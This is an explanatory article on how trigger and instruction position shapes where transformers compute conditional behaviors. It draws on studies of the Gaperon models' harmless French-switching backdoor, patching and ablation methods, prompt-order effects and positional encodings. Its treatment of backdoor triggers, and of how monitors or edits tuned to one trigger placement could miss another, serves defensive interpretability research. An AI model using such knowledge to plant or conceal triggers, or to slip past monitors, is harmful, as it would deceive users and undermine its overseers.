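# How Token Position Affects Where Transformers Compute Conditional Behaviors

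## What it means to ask where a conditional behavior is computed

A conditional behavior is something a language model does only when its input meets a condition, such as following a system prompt or refusing a dangerous request. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example to study in a family of English-French models. These models normally continue English text in English, but they switch to French if the text contains a certain sequence of three Latin words. The Latin sequence is a trigger, meaning a word, phrase or property of the input that training has tied to a particular behavior. The hidden behavior that the trigger sets off is a backdoor. The models' developers deliberately made this backdoor harmless and included it so that other researchers could study it.

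Suppose the Latin phrase comes at the start of a long English prompt instead of at the end, and the model still switches to French. A user would see the same behavior, but the computation must differ somewhat, because information about the phrase now has to cross the whole prompt before it can affect the first word of the reply. Only experiments can show whether the same parts of the network cause the switch in both cases, and at the same stage. Stating that question precisely requires some knowledge of how the network is built.

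### From text to the next token

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three Latin words become nine tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time.

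The layers in between follow the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, the eight-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, which has 32 layers. At every token position, the model carries a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and each layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

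Each layer makes its additions in two steps. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ changes in layer $l$ like this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

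The first line describes the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Gaperon-8B has 32 of them in each layer. The second line describes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector without access to any other position.

What a head copies depends on a calculation of relevance. From the vector at the current position $i$ the head computes a query $q_i$, and from the vector at each available position $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key fixes the weight of position $j$:

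$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that converts the mixture of values back to the size of the residual stream. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If three positions score 3, 0 and 0, the head takes about 91% of its mixture from the first and 4.5% from each of the others.

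The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend to itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Only the last token of a prompt can therefore attend to the whole prompt. Since MLPs never mix positions, a phrase at the start can influence the reply only through attention heads, whether one head moves its information directly or several move it in stages.

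The Gaperon experiments use plain running text, but a chat assistant receives a conversation that software has arranged according to a chat template. The system message comes first and gives standing instructions about the model's role and limits (*TEMPLATEFUZZ*, 2026). The user's message follows. Special tokens mark whose turn it is and where each turn begins and ends (*ChatBug*, 2024, gives the standard layout). A few of these fixed tokens, called the template region, stand between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so a phrase at the very end of a user's message is not at the end of the input. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that the safety decisions of many chat models rely heavily on information gathered in this region. An early condition in a chat is also very often a system instruction, so an experimenter who compares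 early and late conditions has to separate the effect of position from the effect of message role.

### Position, layer and component

Asking where a model computes a conditional behavior, such as the switch to French, can mean asking about token positions, layers or components, and research on Gaperon has produced an answer to each. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) report that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. They also identify individual components, such as head 17 in layer 27 of the 8B model. Kulumba and colleagues point to the last token position in the prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) specify such locations by layer and position for the residual stream or an MLP's output, and by layer, head and position for an attention head's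 output.

Moving the phrase can change one coordinate without changing the others. In a 200-token prompt with the trigger in the first nine tokens, a head working at token 200 might attend directly to the trigger. The head and layer are then the same as before, and only the distance has grown. Alternatively, a head might copy the trigger's information onto a token in the middle, such as a full stop, and a different head in a later layer might read it from there. The computation then uses new components and finishes deeper in the model, and a token unrelated to the trigger carries its signal.

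A list of attention heads can leave out the token positions at which those heads matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the heads that the small model GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name. They replaced each head's output at all positions at once, which identifies the head but not the token at which it mattered. Position-aware circuit methods also identify the token.

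### The condition position and the decision position

The condition position is where the trigger or instruction appears in the input. The decision position is the token position at which the model's internal state determines whether the behavior occurs. It is often the last token of the prompt, since the model predicts the first token of the reply from the vector there. Moving the trigger or instruction from the start of the prompt to the end changes the condition position, but the decision position may well stay the same.

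Refusal gives direct evidence that the two can differ. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the internal vectors of chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later. At the end of the instruction, the vectors group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to comply. At the end of the prompt, they group by whether the model refuses. The model can attend to the complete request from both tokens, so the difference comes from what it has computed at each.

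The Gaperon circuit experiments could not show whether the signal gathers on the trigger's last token or the prompt's last token. Kulumba and colleagues appended the trigger to the end of each English passage, so the ninth trigger token was also the last token of the prompt. They found that the whole effect runs through that one position, which would happen in either case. The two cases differ when the trigger is at the start of the prompt. If the signal gathers on the trigger's last token, the model has to carry the finished signal across the prompt. If it gathers on the prompt's last token, the model has to assemble it there from nine distant tokens.

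### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and Nanda give an example. In a clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores its internal values. A corrupted run uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A third, patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one internal value with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the value at that location caused the change.

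For the French trigger, the clean run contains the Latin words and the corrupted run has random noise or ordinary English words in their place. Kulumba and colleagues scored each run by its logit difference (LD), the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. They then expressed the effect of a patch as a percentage:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

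In the experiments, the median score was about +5.5 in the clean run and about −0.9 when noise replaced the trigger. If patching one component into the corrupted run lifted the score from −0.9 to +3.1, for example, recovery would be (3.1 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) = 4.0 / 6.4, or 62.5%. A recovery of 0% would mean that the patch left the score unchanged, and 100% would mean that it restored the full preference for French.

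These percentages depend on the choice of corruption. When common English words replaced the trigger, the corrupted median was −2.4, so the same patched score of +3.1 would count as 70%. The choice can also change the patched score itself. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the clean vector at the last position in layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Their explanation is that noise had badly damaged the vectors at the other trigger positions, which heads in layers 4 to 7 still had to use. Recovery measured at one position therefore depends partly on the state of the others.

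Moving the trigger makes patching harder still. The standard procedure copies a value from a position in one run to the same position in the other, so the two prompts have to line up. Lasnier and colleagues ensured this by comparing the real trigger with fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in every word. A prompt with the trigger first does not line up with a prompt with the trigger last, so the experimenter has to decide which positions correspond.

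In ablation, the experimenter switches off a component in a run where the behavior occurs and checks whether the behavior still occurs. To switch the component off, the experimenter overwrites its output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value from a corrupted run. Kulumba and colleagues report the result as mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery. If an ablation drops the score from +5.5 to −0.6, recovery is about 5% and mitigation about 95%.

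Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior depends on the component. A component can pass one test and fail the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits. If an output requires both A and B, removing A from a clean run destroys the behavior, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behavior back, but removing A changes nothing because B remains. Real models have similar redundancy in backup heads, which take over part of the main head's work when an experimenter disables it. An early trigger may make ablation results harder to interpret, since any later token could hold a copy of the trigger's information.

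A linear probe reads a model's activations without intervening on them. Researchers collect vectors from the residual stream, label them (as French or English, for example) and train a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present at that layer and position but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. A probe can also miss information that the model does use. In Gaperon-8B, probes trained on ordinary French and English classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers eliminated the switch to French. The signal was therefore present in a form that these probes did not detect.

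### What a defender needs to know

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger or where in a prompt it will appear. A monitor covers particular layers and positions, and an edit disables particular components. If the defender chose these from experiments with the trigger at the end of the prompt, the monitor or edit will work for other placements only if the mechanism stays in the same place when the trigger moves. For example, an edit could disable the heads that fetch a nearby trigger but leave other heads that can fetch a distant one.

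Targeting the decision position covers every route to the behavior, but it can also disrupt the model's ordinary work, because both end there. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position removes the switch to French and can also make the model produce nonsense.

Attention heads raise the same difficulty. In models of three sizes, Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the ordinary choice of output language. The two lists shared three to six heads. Ablating the shared heads in the 8B model made it worse at predicting German text, whether the German was ordinary or set off by a second trigger. The same ablation had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models, so in that case the models could do without heads that had stood out in patching. The researchers attributed this to the large share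 of French in the training data.

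## What the causal mask lets an early and a late condition affect

Part of the difference between an early and a late condition follows from the causal mask alone. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ depends only on the token there. Now take any layer and suppose that each vector entering it depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Because the heads at position $i$ read only positions 1 to $i$ and the MLP reads only its own, the vectors leaving the layer have the same property, and the argument repeats for the next layer. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

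$$x_i^{l} = f_i^{l}(t_1, \dots, t_i) \quad \text{at every layer } l$$

Changing a token can alter the vectors at its own position and at later ones, but never at earlier ones. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an induction of this kind to show that when a prompt comes before other content, the vectors at the prompt's positions depend only on the prompt, while those at the content's positions depend on both.

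In a 32-layer model, a nine-token trigger at the start of a 200-token input can alter the vectors at the 191 positions after it, which is 191 × 32 = 6,112 vectors besides its own. At the end of the input, the same trigger can alter only its own vectors. If a chat template adds five tokens after the user's message, a late trigger can also alter the 5 × 32 = 160 vectors at those positions.

When an instruction comes after a document, the model processes the document without access to the instruction. If the instruction asks for every date in the text, the document's vectors may well contain the dates, but they can't mark them as wanted. The model has to select the dates at the instruction's own tokens, at the template tokens or during the reply. Reply tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to the condition wherever it appears, so the restriction is tightest for the first token of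 the reply.

The causal mask also affects patching experiments. When the trigger comes last, the clean and corrupted runs have identical vectors at every position before it, so patching those positions changes nothing. Patching can have an effect only at the trigger's own positions and at any template tokens after it. When the trigger comes first, patching any position in the prompt could have an effect.

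### What a prefix can change in later tokens

How an early condition alters later vectors depends on the attention formula. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analyzed prefixes, which are trained vectors placed before the input at every layer while the model's weights stay fixed. Ordinary text at the start of a prompt is a special case. A prefix at position 0 adds one term to the denominator of the softmax and leaves the scores of the content tokens in that layer alone, so all their weights shrink by the same factor:

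$$a'_{ij} = (1 - a'_{i0})\, a_{ij}, \qquad o'_i = a'_{i0}\, v_0 + (1 - a'_{i0})\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's mixture of values, and primes mark quantities with the prefix present. If three content positions score 3, 0 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example, a prefix that also scores 3 takes 47.6% of the attention and leaves the content positions with 47.6%, 2.4% and 2.4%. The first content position still gets 20 times as much as either of the others. Within one layer, then, the prefix can only take a share of the attention and add its own value vector, and cannot redirect a head from one content token to another.

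The prefix can do more in the next layer, because the vectors that the heads compare there already contain its contribution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in deep language models. They see a different weakness, which is that the prefix competes with the input for attention, so it gets a smaller share as the input grows.

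Petrov and colleagues also trained small transformers to test what a prefix can do. A one-layer model that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order never sorted them in descending order when given a prefix, though retraining all its weights raised its accuracy to 85%. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The attention outputs at the last input position clustered by prefix, which suggests that the prefix selected among skills the model already had. A planted trigger plausibly only needs to make this kind of selection, since training has already put the behavior into the weights.

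*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves related limits for prompts made of ordinary tokens. A model that cannot solve a long task unaided will, with high probability, still fail when given a prompt much shorter than the task. With a prompt much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token.

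*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) gives an unusually direct comparison of positions because it trained the vectors separately for each one. GPT-2 had to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. Vectors placed before the table scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references, while vectors placed between the table and the output scored 66.7 to 67.9. The paper's explanation is that only vectors before the table can affect how the model processes it. The difference is small, so most of what the early vectors achieved did not depend on changing how the model processed the table.

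### When the evidence comes after the answer options

The mask can lower accuracy much more in reading comprehension. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, all of which apply the causal mask throughout. Each prompt contained a passage, a question and four answer options, with the passage either first or last. Across four datasets, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, a gap of 14.7 points. The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones.

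Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the vectors at the option tokens. When the passage comes last, those vectors depend only on the question and options, so they contain no information about whether the passage supports an option. The last token of the prompt can attend to everything, but it has to compare the passage with options that the model processed without the passage.

Ok and Lee tested two rival explanations. The first was that models had seen the passage-first format more often in training. If instruction tuning were responsible, tuned models should have a larger gap than their base versions, but nine matched pairs had nearly equal gaps, 14.1 points for the tuned models and 14.7 for the base ones. Five worked examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These tests do not exclude a preference learned from pretraining text, which both versions share. The second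 explanation was that models forget the options while processing the passage. But when asked to repeat the options, the models reproduced 94.7% of them with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

Comparing architectures tests the mask more directly. Flan-T5 models, whose encoder has no causal mask, had a gap of 2.3 points. Encoder-only models such as BERT had a gap near zero, but they scored 21% to 24% on four-option questions, no better than guessing, so they could hardly have shown one. Dream, a seven-billion-parameter diffusion model, is a better control. It fills in text over several steps and lets tokens within a block attend in both directions. Its base version scored 77.6% with the passage first and 78.0% with it last. FalconMamba-7B, which has no softmax attention but still processes text from left to right, had a gap of about 18 points. Left-to-right processing therefore looks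 like the cause, with or without attention.

Ok and Lee then intervened on the path between passage and options:

- **Blocking attention.** In passage-first prompts, they stopped option tokens from attending to the passage. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%, well below the level with the passage last, so the block did more damage than moving the passage. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answered about 93% of one dataset's science questions with the passage last but only 24.5% under the block.
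- **Patching option vectors.** In passage-last prompts, they replaced the option vectors in the middle-to-late layers with those from the passage-first run. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average, but it fell in six of the 21 models.
- **Repeating the options.** A second copy of the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points on average and helped every model.
- **Reasoning aloud.** Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap to 7.5 points. Accuracy fell in both orders, however, and the gap narrowed because the passage-first order lost more. The scoring method also changed, from comparing the scores of the four letters to extracting an answer from generated text.

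A test on Gemini 3 Flash Preview gives cleaner evidence about reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy with the passage last rose from 75.5% to 90.9%, and the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. Without reasoning, Gemini scored 66.4% when it had no passage, so it made some use of a late passage.

Passage tokens that come after the options can attend to them, so the model could match evidence to options there and pass the result on. The mask therefore does not force the whole comparison onto the last token, contrary to what Ok and Lee suggest. The 14.7-point gap shows that these models do too little of this earlier matching. The mask alone also cannot explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D, because it hides a late passage from all four options equally.

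The effect also appears without answer options. Ten models wrote free answers to questions about a passage. Their average overlap with the correct answer (F1, out of 100) was 61.2 with the question last and 49.5 with it first. When Ok and Lee added four distracting passages, the scores fell to 39.9 and 24.7, respectively.

The models did worse when the question came before the passage than when it came after, even though an early question can influence every passage token. For conditional behaviors, this means the number of positions a condition can influence is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the model's behavior. A late instruction can affect only positions near the end, but those positions can attend to all the evidence.

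Ok and Lee did not test triggers or system prompts, so the gap they found may not carry over to either. The Latin phrase that makes Gaperon switch to French is nine tokens long, and the model can recognize it from those tokens alone, wherever it appears. Following a system prompt that forbids discussing a subject is closer to reading comprehension, because the model has to compare the rule with a later request.

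### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the prompt can supply information that a token lacked because it came too early, since every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models without reasoning. Repetition improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it significantly in none. In one task, where the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%.

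Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as expected from the causal mask. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition improved results on 5 of 28 tests, worsened them on 1 and made no significant difference on 22. The researchers point out that reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt anyway.

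A full second copy may be unnecessary. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appended only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. This kept most of the benefit while using 59.4% of the memory that full repetition needs for stored keys and values.

### Instructions before and after a document

Long documents put an early instruction far from the reply. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongReason*, placed a question before or after 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of text that contained the relevant facts among unrelated passages. The models, all from 2024, could reason step by step before answering. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

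| Model | 8K tokens, question after | 8K tokens, question before | 128K tokens, question after | 128K tokens, question before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 68.2 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.0 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 66.2 |

Putting the question last helped in most cases, but for Claude the benefit disappeared at the longest input length. Position matters less for short inputs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that placing an instruction before rather than after a competition mathematics problem changed scores by less than two percentage points.

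The best position for an instruction also depends on where the model has to apply it. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on documents with missing sentences and put the instruction near the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instruction and fell for distant ones. An early question can help when the model works through the text with the question in view. *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025) had GPT-4o mini tag relevant passages before answering. At 64,000 tokens, putting the question first did especially well on one task, though each score is based on only 25 questions.

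Some placement effects do not depend on the causal mask. *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) varied the query's position in prompts for diffusion language models. The models did best on arithmetic word problems with the query at the end, and on Sudoku with it at the start. In both cases, the query tokens attended most to the examples next to them.

Studies of instructions, as opposed to questions, also tend to find that later placement is more effective. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that when a model condenses a long context, a side constraint survives more often the later it appears. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed two conflicting instructions inside realistic text, and the later one took precedence more than half the time in 25 of 26 model settings. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance ranged from 26% for an instruction in a tool description to 65% for a repeated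 one, but the instruction's content explained four times as much of the variance as its placement.

These results do not show which tokens read the instruction. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied this question in a model that processes images and text. The model lists letters in an image from left to right unless the prompt asks for the reverse, so the reversal is a conditional behavior. Blocking every later token from attending to the instruction returned the model to its left-to-right answer in 86.9% to 100% of cases. Blocking attention to seven other tokens of the question did so in at most 5.2%. The researchers then blocked each of the model's 1,152 attention heads in turn and found that a small set of them reads the instruction. Because the main test blocked all later positions at once, it does not show whether the end of the prompt reads the instruction directly or receives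 it through tokens in between.

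## Positional encodings, and input length as a condition

The causal mask determines which tokens a head can attend to, but it gives only indirect information about how far away they are. Most models therefore also use a positional encoding, a numerical signal of each token's position. Moving a trigger changes this signal, and one recently studied backdoor uses the signal itself as its trigger.

### Why attention needs a signal for order

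A transformer with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings computes the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog," so it cannot represent who bit whom. A head's output at "dog" is a weighted sum over all the tokens in the sentence, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Both sentences supply the same keys and values, so the head's output at "dog" is the same in both. The MLP processes each vector separately, so the same argument applies at every layer.

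Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained transformers to fill in missing words, with and without positional encodings. Perplexity was 147 without an encoding and about 4 with each of three encodings. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

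A causal mask lets a transformer distinguish token orders without positional encodings, but this takes two layers. In the first layer, C attends to the same three vectors in the sequences A B C and B A C, so its output is the same in both. A attends only to itself in A B C but to both B and itself in B A C, so its output differs. In the second layer, C attends to A's output and can therefore distinguish the two orders.

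Causal models use this effectively. Haviv and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model without a positional encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for one with learned position embeddings. They also trained a small classifier to predict each token's position from its vector. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of the network, began to predict position within four layers, and by the middle layers was about as accurate as on the model with learned embeddings. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the loss of the model without an encoding from about 4 to about 11, so it relies on their order.

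Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model in effect counts the tokens before each position. An attention head could do this by spreading its attention evenly over the tokens so far, if the first token has a distinctive value vector. The first token's share of attention would drop from 1/4 at position 4 to 1/5 at position 5, but only from 1/100 to 1/101 between positions 100 and 101. The count would therefore become less precise later in the text, which is consistent with the classifier being more accurate near the beginning.

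Transformers may not need training to carry information about position. In experiments from *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), a causal transformer with random, frozen weights already carried this information, with more of it in deeper layers. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, offer another possible source of it. In both trained and untrained models, nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones.

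### The main encoding schemes

**Absolute embeddings** add a vector for position $i$ to the token's own vector before the first layer. Some models, such as GPT-3, learn these vectors in training, and others, such as the original transformer, compute them from sine and cosine waves. The same trigger word therefore enters the network as a different vector at position 5 than at position 150, and the model has to learn to treat both as the same trigger.

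**Distance penalties** leave the token vectors alone and lower the attention scores instead. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts an amount proportional to distance, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, write as

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)$$

With a slope $m$ of 0.05, a token 7 positions back loses 0.35 from its score and one 190 positions back loses 9.5. The larger penalty divides the token's weight by about 13,000 before the softmax normalizes the weights. A head with this slope can hardly retrieve a trigger from the start of a long prompt unless the content match is very strong.

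**RoPE** (rotary positional embedding) rotates queries and keys. In two dimensions, it turns the query at position $i$ by an angle $i\theta$ and the key at position $j$ by $j\theta$. A rotation by angle $\varphi$ is the matrix

$$R(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and successive rotations add up, so the score becomes

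$$(R(i\theta)\,q)^\top (R(j\theta)\,k) = q^\top R(-i\theta)\,R(j\theta)\,k = q^\top R((j-i)\theta)\,k$$

The two positions now appear only as a difference. If the query originally points at angle $\alpha$ and the key at angle $\beta$, the same score is $|q||k|\cos(\alpha - \beta + (i-j)\theta)$.

Take a query at position 12 and a key at position 5, both of length 1 and pointing the same way, with $\theta = 0.1$ radians per token. An experimenter can change their position IDs, the numbers that RoPE uses as $i$ and $j$, without changing the text:

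| Change to every position ID | Query | Key | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 7 | cos 0.7 = 0.76 |
| Add 40 | 52 | 45 | 7 | cos 0.7 = 0.76 |
| Double | 24 | 10 | 14 | cos 1.4 = 0.17 |
| Triple | 36 | 15 | 21 | cos 2.1 = −0.50 |

The score falls with distance here only because the query and key started out aligned. If the key points 0.7 radians ahead of the query, the score is highest at a distance of 7. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that for any query and any distance there is a key whose score peaks at that distance, and use this to argue against the common view that RoPE is useful because it weakens attention to distant tokens. So unlike ALiBi, RoPE doesn't automatically put an early trigger at a disadvantage.

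A real head has many dimensions, which RoPE divides into pairs that turn at different speeds, or frequencies. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns 1 radian per token and the slowest about 1/10,000 of a radian. Over 7 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than a full turn, while the slowest turns by 0.0007 radians, which makes almost no difference to the score. In Llama 3, the slowest pair turns only about 1/500,000 of a radian per token, to suit longer inputs.

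Adding 40 to every position ID leaves every attention score in a pure RoPE model unchanged, whereas inserting 40 tokens before the text adds 40 terms to the softmax denominator and so lowers the other tokens' weights. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this change in the denominator as one of two ways RoPE models get information about absolute position. The other runs through the residual stream, starting from the first token, which can attend only to itself. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, they found the effect overwhelmingly in the first five positions, about a quarter as strong over the next seven, and small after the first 25. Moving a phrase from position 100 to position 200 should therefore matter little in this respect, while moving it to the start could matter more.

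### Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, distinguish positional from symbolic behavior in attention heads. When tokens trade places, a head acts positionally if its scores stay with the positions, and symbolically, or by content, if its scores follow the tokens. A head can do both at once only by spreading its attention evenly.

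An experiment on Gemma 2 2B used prompts that listed 256 people and their favorite colors, then asked about one person. Swapping blocks of the list showed whether the attention weights stayed put or moved. Heads in early layers acted mostly by position and heads in late layers mostly by content. The balance also depended on where the answer was. Content dominated when the question concerned the first person on the list, and the balance gradually reversed for people later in the list. A head labeled positional or content-based for one placement of the answer may therefore need a different label for another.

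The two behaviors use different RoPE frequencies. When Urrutia and colleagues isolated each frequency within a head, low frequencies were associated with content and moderately high ones with position. A low-frequency pair of dimensions barely rotates over the length of a prompt, so its contribution depends almost entirely on which tokens match. Barbero and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma 7B by measuring the magnitude of each frequency's component in the queries and keys. Most of the magnitude was in the lowest frequencies. The exceptions included two first-layer heads that rely on the highest frequencies, one attending to the current token and the other to the token before it.

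The two studies disagree about the very highest frequencies, which Urrutia and colleagues associate with nearly even attention. This may be partly because they examine one frequency at a time. A pair that turns 1 radian per token returns to the same angle about every 6.3 tokens, so it can't single out one distance on its own, though several fast pairs together can.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that always attend a fixed number of tokens back. In Qwen2.5-7B, some of these heads attend 0, 1 or 2 tokens back and others more than 500. The pattern persisted when they replaced the text with random tokens. Before rotation, the queries in such a head are nearly the same for every token, and so are the keys, so content hardly affects the scores and RoPE determines where the peak falls. The key that points 0.7 radians ahead of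 its query is a two-dimensional version of this mechanism.

Barbero and colleagues prove with a simple counterexample that a head without positional encoding cannot reliably attend to the previous token. If the input repeats one token, all the keys are identical, so the head cannot tell the positions apart. Many heads select tokens by both position and content. One head in Gemma 7B attends to an apostrophe only when it is the immediately preceding token. The head uses high frequencies to check the position, and Barbero and colleagues think it uses a low frequency to attend to the first token otherwise.

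The encoding also affects how a model implements a given type of attention head. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) compared previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in seven models. With learned absolute embeddings, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of adjacent positions. In RoPE models, the strongest of these heads rely on rotation. When Li removed the rotational part of the attention scores from one previous-token head in each of three RoPE models, the models lost induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. A circuit found in GPT-2, which has learned embeddings, may therefore work differently in a modern RoPE model even if the heads appear to do the same thing. Small models that Li trained with such mechanisms restricted still learned induction in another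 way, but more slowly.

A model may process a trigger phrase, such as the Latin one in Gaperon, in two steps. Heads that attend one or two tokens back can join the words in the right order, because under RoPE those short distances stay the same wherever the phrase appears. Since the distance from the phrase to the end of the prompt varies, heads that match content would then carry the result there. If this is right, moving the phrase should leave recognition in the same early layers and mainly change how the signal travels afterward.

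### Models that mix layers with and without an encoding

Many recent models assign these jobs to different layers by design. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight billion parameters at Cohere and tested whether they could find a sentence hidden in a long text. At 65,000 tokens, the model with RoPE in every layer scored 9.8, and the model with no positional embedding (NoPE) scored 9.0. The NoPE model also did slightly worse on ordinary benchmarks.

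When the two kinds of layer alternated, the layers without an encoding attended strongly to the hidden sentence, while the RoPE layers gave it almost no attention and concentrated on nearby text. The training objective did not require this split. Yang and colleagues then limited the RoPE layers to a sliding window, so each token could attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. At 128,000 tokens, this version scored 9.6, compared with 7.4 for the model with RoPE throughout. Their final design has three sliding-window RoPE layers for every full-range layer without an encoding.

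Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalog of model designs, shows how common the pattern had become by late 2026. Meta's October model has 46 sliding-window layers with RoPE and 16 full-range layers without positional encoding. Models from Marin and Aleph Alpha combine the same two kinds of layers in different ratios. Mistral's October model alternates three RoPE layers with one layer that has no positional encoding. A few other models use a learned bias for relative distance instead.

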